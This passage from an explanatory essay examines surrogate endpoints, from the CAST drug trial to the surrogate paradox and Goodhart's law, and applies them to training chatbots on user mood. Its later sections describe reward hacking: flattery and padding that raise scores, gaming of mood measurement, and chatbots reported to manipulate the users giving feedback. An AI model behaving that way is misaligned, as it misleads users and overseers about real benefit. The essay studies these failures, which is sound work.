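The trial's safety board reviewed the data in April 1989. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 1.6 to 4.5, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

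The final analysis included 43 more patients. Journal Watch (1991) gives its totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. They break down as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

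Most of the excess deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. The reason was still unknown in 1991, though Maloney had suggested that a rhythm drug might make fibrillation easier to trigger when part of the heart loses its blood supply. Fainting, heart failure, angina and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a company that had added them to its surrogates would still have missed the harm.

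Records of treated patients alone would have been misleading too. The investigators later combined data from CAST and its successor trial and compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose extra beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, and 34% fewer after adjustment for differences such as earlier heart failure. Patients who responded to the drug seem to have been at lower risk anyway, but a doctor who saw them outlive the others could easily have credited the drug.

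Moricizine showed no clear harm at first, so the trial continued with it as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to recruit higher-risk patients, who had more to gain. They stopped this trial early as well. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it, and a later survival benefit looked very unlikely.

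CAST does not prove that these drugs harm everyone. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to patients with other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. A trial's results in one population, good or bad, may not hold in another.

### Four ways a surrogate can fail

DeMets's *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* describes a scheme he and Fleming published in 1996. In its ideal case, both the disease and the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Real cases can differ from this in four ways.

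First, the surrogate may not be part of how the disease causes harm. Fleming's example is mother-to-baby transmission of HIV. A high level of virus in the mother's blood lowers her count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and also makes her more likely to infect her baby, so a low CD4 count predicts infection without causing it. A drug that raised the mother's CD4 count just before the birth, without reducing the virus, would not be expected to protect the baby.

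A family of drugs that raise HDL ("good") cholesterol may have failed for a similar reason. Two of them, evacetrapib and dalcetrapib, neither helped nor harmed patients in large trials, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*. That is roughly what one would expect if HDL were mostly a sign of good health and not a cause of it. A third, torcetrapib, was harmful. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* identifies 17 blood proteins through which it may have had its unintended effects.

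Second, a disease may lead to the outcome by several paths, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. Some surgical patients carry the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in their noses and are at risk of infected wounds. Fleming describes a trial that tested mupirocin, an antibiotic nasal ointment, in 4,000 surgical patients. After surgery, 4.6% of treated patients still carried the bacterium in their noses, compared with 21.3% on placebo. Yet practically the same share developed a wound infection with it, 2.3% of treated patients and 2.4% on placebo. The bacterium also lives on the skin and in the gut, where the ointment may not have cleared it.

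Third, a good treatment may look weak because it works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, can have effects that last long after a tumour's first response. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 trials of these drugs, in which effects on tumour shrinkage had a correlation of 0.57 with effects on survival (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). The correlation with survival was only 0.42 for effects on the time until a tumour grew again. DeMets also lists a diabetes trial in which strict control of blood sugar increased microaneurysms, small bulges in blood vessels, but helped patients in the long term. The Job Corps trainees whose early earnings fell are an economic example of the same problem.

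Fourth, the treatment may affect the outcome directly, through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Fleming cites a trial of the antibiotic clarithromycin in people with AIDS who had a bacterial infection of the blood. Doctors who chose the dose by bacterial count would have avoided the lowest one, because higher doses cut the amount of bacteria by 80% relative to it. But the lowest dose was the safest. Deaths within twelve weeks rose from 5.7% at 500 mg twice a day to 25.5% at 1,000 mg and 28.0% at 2,000 mg.

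Some drugs work as intended but also have another effect that outweighs the benefit. Psaty and colleagues give the example of clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol. In men with high cholesterol, it reduced the risk of heart disease caused by narrowed arteries by 20% but raised the risk of death from any cause by 44%. Clofibrate would have looked like a success in a trial that counted only heart disease, even though heart disease is much closer to what patients care about than cholesterol is.

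Fleming puts CAST in this fourth group. He thinks that suppressing the extra beats may have done some good, but that the drugs also had an unrecognized harmful effect. The trial measured only each drug's overall effect, so its results can't separate the two. Suppression may instead have done nothing for these patients. In the placebo group, patients with more extra beats were no more likely to die, but everyone in the trial had at least six an hour, and there were too few deaths to settle the question.

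### Surrogates that worked

Some surrogates have been validated. Blood pressure is probably the best known, and Fleming considers it a valid surrogate for stroke based on hundreds of clinical trials. Those trials showed that drugs that lowered blood pressure also prevented strokes, which no amount of data on untreated people could have shown.

This conclusion applies to particular drugs and outcomes. Fleming limits it to well-studied classes, such as beta-blockers and low-dose diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water and salt). For coronary heart disease, the picture is less tidy even within those classes. Psaty and colleagues report a combined analysis of trials of three treatments, all of which lowered blood pressure:

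| Treatment | Reduction in coronary heart disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dose diuretics | 28% | 15% to 39% |
| High-dose diuretics | 1% | −18% to 17% |
| Beta-blockers | 7% | −9% to 20% |

A negative number means an increase in disease. The first two rows involve the same class of drug at different doses, so even the dose can change how much disease a given fall in blood pressure prevents.

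Doctors now routinely judge HIV treatment by viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Unlike the CD4 count in Fleming's example, viral load is on the causal path to transmission. In 2005 Fleming rated a fall to undetectable levels for six months, in people with advanced infection, as reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. That is one step below a validated surrogate in his ranking.

Colon cancer shows how researchers validate a surrogate. About half of patients with one stage of the disease used to die within five years of surgery, because undetected cancer remained. Chemotherapy after surgery is meant to destroy it. Daniel Sargent collected 15 randomized trials of treatments based on the drug 5-fluorouracil, which included 18 comparisons with a control group. For each comparison, he measured the effect on recurrence or death within three years and the effect on death within five.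 Treatments that did more to prevent recurrence also did more to prolong life, so doctors could judge similar drugs after three years instead of five. As in the GAIN trial, however, the surrogate overlapped with the outcome, since both counted the early deaths. Recurrence was also the main cause of death in these patients.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that candidate surrogates usually predict the real outcome for individual patients, but that a treatment's effect on the surrogate more rarely predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. Fleming notes that validating a surrogate takes so many trials measuring the real outcome that it is easier to measure a new drug's effect on that outcome directly.

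Even a validated surrogate may fail when an intervention changes it in a new way. Short courses of HIV drugs around birth make mothers less likely to infect their babies, and Fleming expects the fall in infections to reliably predict how many babies escape AIDS and death. Formula feeding also reduces infections, because breast milk can carry the virus. But where the water is unsafe, formula can give babies fatal bacterial infections, so the same drop in HIV infections would greatly overstate the number of lives saved.

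Psaty and colleagues conclude that surrogates are "most likely valid where least needed". They are safest to rely on when a new drug closely resembles one whose long-term effects doctors already know, and riskiest when the drug works in a new way. Similarly, a chatbot company would be safer relying on surrogates for a minor revision of a well-studied version than for a version trained to behave in new ways.

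### The case for and against early approval

If regulators wait for proof of the final outcome, people may die before they can get a drug that works. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a treatment for a serious illness on the basis of a surrogate while further trials test whether it helps patients. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", but it does not have to be validated.

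Fleming interprets this phrase strictly. He thinks doctors should have considerable evidence that the surrogate captures the main way the disease does harm, and that the drug has no important harmful effects the surrogate would miss. The statistical evidence should agree, and the effect should be large and lasting. One of his examples is a treatment that delays the progression of advanced cancer by three months in people who expect to live six to eight months. Full validation requires much stronger evidence. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, a 2025 review, explains that regulators want trials to show that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, a requirement close to Prentice's surrogacy condition.

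The argument for early approval is strongest when patients have little time and no alternative. Someone with advanced cancer cannot wait five years for a survival trial and may reasonably accept a large risk that the drug won't help. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* describes regulators who approved drugs on surrogates because the disease progressed rapidly and no other treatment existed.

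Opponents of relying on surrogates worry about what happens after approval. Psaty and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to recruit people for a trial of a drug they can already get from their doctor. Confidence in the drug can also make the trial seem unethical, as it did before CAST. And if the drug is harmful, many more people will have taken it by the time anyone finds out. The Pink Sheet's *SURROGATE ENDPOINTS FOR AIDS DRUGS* reported that Fleming used CAST as his warning when a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, discussed surrogates for AIDS drugs.

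The FDA has also long relied on surrogates to grant ordinary approval to drugs for heart disease risk factors, and later evidence has supported some of these approvals but not others. It approved statins because they lowered cholesterol in small, short studies, and large trials later found major reductions in heart disease and stroke. It approved the appetite suppressant dexfenfluramine for reducing weight, but the drug left the market after its harms proved greater than the early trials had suggested. Psaty and colleagues would prefer that companies test such drugs' effects on heart attacks and strokes before approval. Failing that, they want the FDA to require a trial lasting three to five years after approval.

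Much of this disagreement depends on how sick the patients are. Psaty and colleagues calculate from a trial in older people with high blood pressure that doctors must treat about 120 people for a year to prevent one stroke or coronary event. Most people who take such a drug get no benefit in a given year, so even a rare side effect can cancel the gain. Similarly, only 3.9% of CAST patients on placebo died within a year, according to *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991). A perfect drug could therefore have saved at most about four people in a hundred, fewer than encainide and flecainide killed.

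A general-purpose chatbot is more like a blood-pressure pill than a last-resort cancer drug. Most of its users are not in danger, the average benefit to each is probably small, and they can wait for better evidence. The case for moving faster is stronger for a chatbot that serves people in acute distress who can't get other help, although mistakes would also do them more harm.

### Selecting drugs is a form of optimization

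Anyone who compares several treatments and keeps the one with the best surrogate score is optimizing that score. CAPS compared four drugs and discarded the one that suppressed extra heartbeats least. In CAST, doctors then searched for a drug and dose that suppressed the extra beats in each patient's recordings. Every active treatment had therefore passed a test on the surrogate before the randomized comparison began, but the test did not screen out a treatment that more than doubled the death rate.

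It is less clear whether the selection made things worse. If the same action on the heart's electrical system both removed extra beats and made fatal rhythms more likely, choosing the strongest suppressors would also have meant choosing the most dangerous drugs. But nobody tested imipramine, the drug that CAPS rejected, for its effect on survival, so it might have been just as harmful.

Medicine's main safeguard is to trust a surrogate only for treatments similar to those that have already passed long-term trials. This is hard to apply to a chatbot because it changes with every training update, whereas doctors had only a handful of drugs to choose from, and each stayed the same while they studied it. The company would have to decide how far a chatbot can change before it counts as a new treatment.

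## How can a treatment raise a good predictor of wellbeing and lower wellbeing?

CAST is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though people with better surrogate scores tend to have better outcomes.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the paradox more strictly, requiring that raising the surrogate itself improve the outcome, not just that the two be correlated. They showed that a treatment can still do harm under this definition. For example, even if a chat style improves mood and better mood improves later wellbeing, the style could still lower wellbeing. They also found that surrogates could meet several formal criteria that statisticians had already proposed and still produce the paradox.

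### Three ways to get the sign wrong

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as signs of brain disease, lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 to ask before relying on a surrogate. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Could the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on the surrogate?

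We can draw causes as arrows. A company hopes for a simple chain, chat style → tonight's mood → wellbeing at three months. The numbers in the next three examples are invented.

Suppose the chat style also affects later wellbeing directly, and not only through mood. Women who have quarrelled with a sister tell the chatbot about it, and in the new style it takes their side. Their mood that evening is 6 points higher, and each point raises their WHO-5 score three months later by 0.5 points, a gain of 3. But the replies also persuade them that the sister is entirely to blame. Some of them stop speaking to her, which lowers the group's average score by 5 points, for a net loss of 2. Fleming's explanation of CAST has the same structure.

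A common cause can affect both mood and later wellbeing. People with a secure temperament have cheerful chats, and they also tend to be doing well three months later. Suppose their mood averages 70 and their later WHO-5 score 58, against 50 and 45 for everyone else. Across the two groups, each extra point of mood goes with 0.65 more points on the WHO-5. Suppose also that temperament produces this whole pattern and hides a small harm: each point of mood that the chatbot adds lowers later wellbeing by 0.1, because people who leave a chat cheerful are slightly less likely to ring a friend. A style that raises mood by 10 points then lowers the WHO-5 by 1, instead of producing the gain of 6.5 that the records would lead us to expect. If mood had no effect on later wellbeing, the expected gain would not appear, as in McKenzie's example of wage subsidies in Jordan.

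Even in the simple chain, the predictor can mislead if the treatment raises it mainly in some people and it improves later wellbeing mainly in others. Suppose 60% of users are putting off a problem, such as an unpaid debt. A joking style lifts their mood by 10 points, but feeling better makes it easier to keep ignoring the debt, so each point of mood lowers their later wellbeing by 0.2 points. The other 40% are lonely. A better mood would get them out of the house, and each point would raise their later wellbeing by 0.8 points, but the jokes don't cheer them up. On average, the style raises mood by 6 points, and a point of mood raises later wellbeing by 0.2 points. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted gain of 1.2 points. But the lonely users gain nothing and the others lose 2 points each, so the actual average change is a loss of 1.2 points.

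A single formula covers all three cases. For each person, let *m* be the style's effect on mood, *k* the effect of one point of mood on later wellbeing, and *r* the style's effect by every other route. Let *b* be the slope between mood and later wellbeing in the older data. The forecast is the average of *m* times *b*, and it misses the truth by

true effect − forecast = average *r* − average *m* × (*b* − average *k*) + covariance of *m* and *k*

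The covariance is negative when the people whose mood rises most are those who benefit least from a better mood.

| Example | Effect on mood | Slope *b* | Forecast | True effect | Term that causes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking sides in a quarrel | 6 | 0.5 | +3 | −2 | average *r* = −5 |
| Secure temperament | 10 | 0.65 | +6.5 | −1 | *b* − average *k* = 0.75 |
| Jokes | 6 | 0.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 | covariance = −2.4 |

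Real chat styles could easily have all three problems at once. The errors may also partly cancel, or make the forecast too pessimistic.

### A correlation of 0.8 and harm to everyone

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, construct a case in which the surrogate and the outcome can be almost perfectly correlated while the treatment harms every kind of person equally. With *W* for the treatment, as before, their two equations are

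*S* = *W* + *aX* + noise

*Y* = −*W* + *aX* + noise

A coin flip determines whether a person gets the treatment (*W* = 1) or not (*W* = 0). *X*, which could stand for a secure temperament, is 1 for a random half of the population and 0 for the rest. The number *a* sets how strongly *X* affects both measurements. The two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

The correlation follows in a few steps. A variable that is 0 or 1 with equal chances has a variance of 1/4, so *aX* has a variance of *a*²/4. It enters both equations with the same sign and adds *a*²/4 to their covariance. The treatment enters with opposite signs and subtracts 1/4. *S* and *Y* each have a variance of *a*²/4 + 1/4 + 1. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives

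correlation = (*a*² − 1) / (*a*² + 5)

At *a* = 5 the correlation is 24/30, or 0.8. At *a* = 10 it is 0.94. The treatment's effects don't depend on *a* at all. It always raises *S* by 1 and lowers *Y* by 1, as the averages for *a* = 5 show:

| | Average *S* | Average *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| Less secure, old style | 0 | 0 |
| Less secure, new style | 1 | −1 |
| Secure, old style | 5 | 5 |
| Secure, new style | 6 | 4 |

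Differences in temperament are five times as large as the effect of the style, so they dominate the correlation. A straight line fitted to users of the old style has a slope of about 0.86. A surrogate index built on this line would predict that the new style raises wellbeing by 0.86, when it actually lowers wellbeing by 1.

Measuring temperament would fix only part of the error. Among old-style users with the same temperament, *S* and *Y* vary only through unrelated noise, so the corrected index would predict no effect. This would remove the false gain but still miss the harm, because nobody in the older data had used the new style. In the trial, *S* and *Y* have a correlation of −0.2 among people with the same temperament, but the company could calculate this only after waiting to measure *Y*.

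The figure of 0.8 mixes treated and untreated people, but a surrogate can also fail when it would agree closely with the outcome if everyone had the same treatment. Statisticians call this agreement the correlation between potential outcomes. Xu and colleagues give a second example in which this correlation can also be as close to 1 as anyone likes, but the treatment lowers the surrogate and raises the outcome by the same amount. A company that followed the surrogate would withhold the treatment, although it helps everyone. A chatbot that tells people uncomfortable truths could be such a treatment.

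### When a company chooses whom to treat

Chatbots can also treat different people differently. An individualized treatment rule takes what a company knows about a person and decides whether that person should get the treatment. Xu and colleagues measure a surrogate by the decisions it leads to, using a quantity they call surrogate regret:

surrogate regret = average *Y* under the best rule for *Y* − average *Y* under the best rule for *S*

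In the first example, the best rule for the surrogate treats everyone and the best rule for the outcome treats no one, so the regret is 1. The regret is zero if the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome have the same sign for every kind of person.

That guarantee disappears when a company can't treat everyone. Suppose it can pay for weekly calls from a counsellor for half its users. Talkative and quiet users are equally common, and the calls help both:

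| | Quiet users | Talkative users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on mood | 3 | 5 |
| Effect on later wellbeing | 3 | 1 |

If the company uses mood to choose whom to call, it calls the talkative users, and average wellbeing across all users rises by 0.5. Calling the quiet users instead would have raised it by 1.5, so the regret is 1. Choosing by coin flip would have raised it by 1. The surrogate gives the right sign for the effect of a call on every user, but it does worse than random assignment because it misranks users by how much they benefit.

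A surrogate can even give the correct average effect and still misdirect these choices. Another example from Xu and colleagues, retold here with chat styles, has three equally common kinds of user:

| Kind of user | Mood, old style | Mood, new style | Later wellbeing, old style | Later wellbeing, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

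Under either style, people with a mood of 2 have an average later wellbeing of 2, and people with a mood of 3 have an average of 3. A surrogate index would correctly estimate that switching everyone to the new style has no average effect. But a company that gave each kind of user the style that lifted their mood would switch only the first kind, who are better off with the old style. Average wellbeing would then be 2, compared with 2.33 if the company changed nothing and 2.67 under the best rule for assigning styles. Passing a test on average effects therefore doesn't show that a surrogate is safe for personalizing a chatbot.

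### The Criteo advertising test

Xu and colleagues also tried their measures on real data, and the surrogates did well. They used records published by the advertising company Criteo, which cover 25.3 million people in experiments that withheld advertisements from a random subset. The outcome was whether a person bought something, which only 0.23% did. The two surrogates were whether the person visited the advertiser's website and whether the person was actually exposed to the advertisement. The researchers used twelve background characteristics to decide who should get advertisements when only 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of people could, and repeated the analysis with four machine learning methods.

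Surrogate regret ranged from 0.000049 to 0.000195, or about 5 to 20 lost purchases per 100,000 people. Choosing by the surrogate always beat choosing at random, by about 27 to 56 purchases per 100,000 people.

Xu and colleagues call the regret small in every setting, which is fair in absolute terms, but purchases were rare to begin with. Their figures imply that at the 5% limit, using the surrogates lost 17% to 32% of the extra purchases the best rule would have brought. At the 20% limit, the loss was 7% to 15%. The surrogates were useful, but worst at identifying the few people on whom an advertisement had the largest effect.

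The test also favoured the surrogates. Both are almost necessary steps towards the outcome, because an advertisement can hardly sell anything to a person who never sees it, and most people who buy from a website have to visit it first. The rules also only decided who got existing advertisements, and nobody rewrote the advertisements to attract more visits.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

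*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions, taken from earlier work by the statistician Layla Parast and colleagues, that together guarantee a treatment which raises the surrogate does not lower the outcome on average:

1. Under either treatment, people with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. In symbols, *P*(*Y*(*w*) > *y*, given *S*(*w*) = *s*) rises with *s*.
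2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that *P*(*S*(1) > *s*) ≥ *P*(*S*(0) > *s*) for every *s*.
3. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment do at least as well: *P*(*Y*(1) > *y*, given *S*(1) = *s*) ≥ *P*(*Y*(0) > *y*, given *S*(0) = *s*).

The three conditions are enough because the change from the old style to the new can be split into two steps. The first step raises the mood scores of the old style's users to match those of the new style's users, but keeps the old relation between mood and wellbeing. By the first two conditions, this can't lower average wellbeing. The second step replaces the old relation with the one that holds under the new style. By the third condition, this can't lower average wellbeing either, and the result is the average for the new style.

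The third condition is weaker than the surrogacy condition, because it allows treated people to do better than untreated people with the same surrogate value, but it is still the hardest to meet. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the first two conditions hold and the third fails badly. Old-style users with a surrogate value of 3 have an average outcome of 4.6, while new-style users with the same value average −0.6. The direct harm accounts for only 1 point of that 5.2-point gap. The rest arises because a new-style user who scores 3 would have scored 2 under the old style, and is therefore much less likely to have a secure temperament than an old-style user who scores 3.

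So the third condition can also fail when the treatment raises wellbeing. If the new style raised everyone's wellbeing by half a point instead of lowering it by one, new-style users with a value of 3 would still average far lower wellbeing than old-style users with the same value. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation is hard to interpret. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers alternative criteria that researchers can test on observed data.

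Hsiao and colleagues see a more serious difficulty. Researchers can check conditions like these only in a study that measured the outcome, but they want to use the surrogate in a new study that didn't. They propose asking how much the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to change before the new treatment became harmful. A computer generates many relations that resemble the one in the old study, applies each to the new surrogate data, and records how often the estimated effect is negative. If even slight changes often make the estimate negative, the surrogate is not safe to use. Researchers still have to decide which changes are plausible, and they can't determine that from the new study's data.

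All these conditions concern averages. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) considers how many people a treatment harms. In its extreme case, the treatment lowers nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, but the treatment still harms some people. For example, a chat style might improve everyone's mood, and a better mood might never harm anyone, but the style might still harm a few people by keeping them up late.

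Even a randomized trial with complete follow-up can't show how many people that is. Suppose half the users of each style are doing well after three months. The style may make no difference to anyone, or it may help half the users and harm the other half. The data fit both possibilities because nobody can observe the same person under both styles. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores a surrogate on the worst case within a range of possibilities that fit the data. If the surrogate gives the wrong direction of effect for individuals in one of those possibilities, its score shrinks towards zero, which amounts to advice to ignore it. Some useful surrogates will also score poorly under this method.

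### How plausible the conditions are for conversations

A company could use its existing records to check the first condition for its old style, and the condition would probably hold for evening mood. It could check the second within days of starting a trial. A joking style that cheers most people but makes the saddest users sadder would fail the second condition, even if it raised average mood. To check the third, the company would need long-term outcomes from people who used the new style.

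Until those outcomes are known, the company has to rely on judgement. The review of eye measurements suggests that a surrogate is more trustworthy if the answer to each of VanderWeele's questions is "probably not", though it notes that the answers are subjective. For conversations about personal problems, "probably not" is hard to defend as an answer to any of the three questions. A chatbot can change what people believe about a partner, what they decide to do about a job, or how much time they spend with friends, and their mood that night may not reflect any of these changes. Temperament, health, money and friendships all plausibly affect both mood and later wellbeing. The people who most enjoy a chat may also not be the ones who most need cheering up.

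Mood is a much weaker basis for a decision than Criteo's visits were, because buying from a website nearly always requires a visit, while a person can be well in three months without having had any cheerful chats. Mood is a better basis for judging a narrow change that has few other ways to affect people's lives, such as fixing a bug that made the chatbot forget what a user had just written.

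## Why does optimizing against a surrogate make failure more likely?

A company that trains a chatbot to raise evening mood uses mood scores to select which changes to keep. Errors in the surrogate then do more harm than they would in a test of a single change, because training is more likely to keep a change if its score overstates its benefit to long-term wellbeing.

Suppose the true effects of different chat styles on later wellbeing average 0 points, with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate estimates each effect with an independent error that also averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, and effects and errors are both normally distributed. If the company tests one style chosen in advance, the expected error is zero. If it tests 100 styles and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that style's estimated gain will average about 3.5 points and its true gain about 1.8. The surrogate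 is equally accurate in both cases, but choosing the highest estimate favours styles whose effects it overestimates.

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers use it to steer the economy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the causes into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

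### Four ways a search can go wrong

The 100-styles example shows the regressional type, in which a search selects lucky errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. It affects even the simplest way of optimizing a chatbot, best-of-*n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* replies and the company sends the one with the highest score. If the true effects and the errors both follow bell curves, the share of the estimated gain that is real equals the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the example, this share is one half.

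Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly harmless on its own because the true outcome still improves, though by less than the score suggests. A company can also adjust for it by discounting scores in proportion to their unreliability, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes it as the easiest type of failure to correct.

A search can also reach replies unlike any in the company's data. In older records, warmer replies may go with better wellbeing across the whole range from curt to friendly. A formula fitted to these records gives its highest scores to replies far warmer than any in them, and nobody knows how such replies affect people. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal type, and a failure of comparability. The formula may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation itself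 may change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge gives false readings in winds stronger than it was built for.

Training can also shift a model's effort towards things that raise the surrogate score but don't improve wellbeing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training reward climbed while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A chatbot trained on mood could similarly fill its replies with compliments instead of addressing the user's problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, sycophantic agreement and invented reasoning as complementary ways for a model to raise its score without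 doing better work.

Finally, a policy can act on the measurement itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. If a chatbot chooses when to ask about mood, training may favour asking right after a joke. If unhappy users are less likely to answer when a chat ends abruptly, training may favour ending their chats that way, which raises the average mood report without improving anyone's mood. In training experiments, some chatbots have learned to manipulate the users who gave them feedback.

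### A worked example: help and flattery

Suppose replies vary in help *h* and flattery *f*, both measured from the average reply. Early mood is *M* = *h* + 2*f*, and later wellbeing is *Y* = *h* − *f*. A unit of flattery raises mood twice as much as a unit of help does, but lowers wellbeing.

In the company's logs, help and flattery are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. *M* has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.04, *Y* has a variance of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and their covariance is 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98. The correlation is 0.98 / √(1.04 × 1.01), or about 0.96. A line fitted to the logs has a slope of 0.98 / 1.04, so the company expects each extra point of mood to bring 0.94 points of wellbeing.

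Now the company looks for the reply that maximizes mood, within the limit *h*² + *f*² = 1. Since flattery counts twice as much as help towards mood, that reply contains twice as much flattery as help: *h* = 1/√5 and *f* = 2/√5. Mood rises by 2.24, and the company predicts that wellbeing will rise by about 2.1, but wellbeing falls by 0.45.

The failure was hard to predict from the logs, because flattery varied so little in them that it accounted for only 4% of the variation in mood. The chosen reply has a flattery level of 0.89, nearly nine standard deviations above average.

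The result changes if the search can move only as far in each direction as the logged replies typically varied. Under this limit, *h*² + *f*²/0.01 = 1, a unit of flattery uses up as much of the limit as ten units of help.

| Limit | Help | Flattery | Mood | Predicted wellbeing | Actual wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*² + *f*² = 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 2.11 | −0.45 |
| *h*² + *f*²/0.01 = 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

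Under the second limit, the prediction is exactly right. If the company relaxes this limit but keeps its shape, replacing the 1 on the right-hand side with 9, predicted and actual wellbeing both rise to 2.88. In this example, users are protected as long as the changes keep the same proportions as in the logs, however large the changes are.

A KL penalty works in much the same way. If help and flattery follow bell curves and training only shifts their averages, the KL divergence from the old policy is ½(*h*² + *f*²/0.01). The second limit therefore amounts to capping this divergence at 0.5 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The flattering policy's divergence would be about 40 nats.

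This protection depends on three strong assumptions. First, help and flattery must have the same effect per unit outside the logged range as inside it. If a little flattery is pleasant and a lot is harmful, even the scaled limit can lead to harm once it is loose enough. Second, the replies must have caused the differences in outcomes seen in the logs. If people with a secure temperament both received more cheerful replies and did better later, the company could stay close to its logs and still misjudge the replies' effect. Third, the penalty must measure distance from the policy that produced the wellbeing data. Developers usually measure it from the model that training started with, which may not be that policy.

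### How performance rises and then falls

Three OpenAI researchers, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), made the classic measurement of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far developers could safely optimize against a reward model. Asking people to judge every version of the language model would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

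The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α mostly sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. (This β is not the strength of a KL penalty.) Best-of-*n* performance peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 and returns to its starting level at a divergence of 25. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

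Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so developers could optimize against them further before performance fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the proxies substantially, while training on the same data four times brought no improvement. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping earlier, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it.

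Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type, in which the policy's replies move away from the proxy's training data. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models. Because the gold model stands in for a rater's choice between two replies, the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters prefer and what is good for them. For wellbeing, that gap may be the larger problem.

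### Newer results on overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements served as the gold standard.

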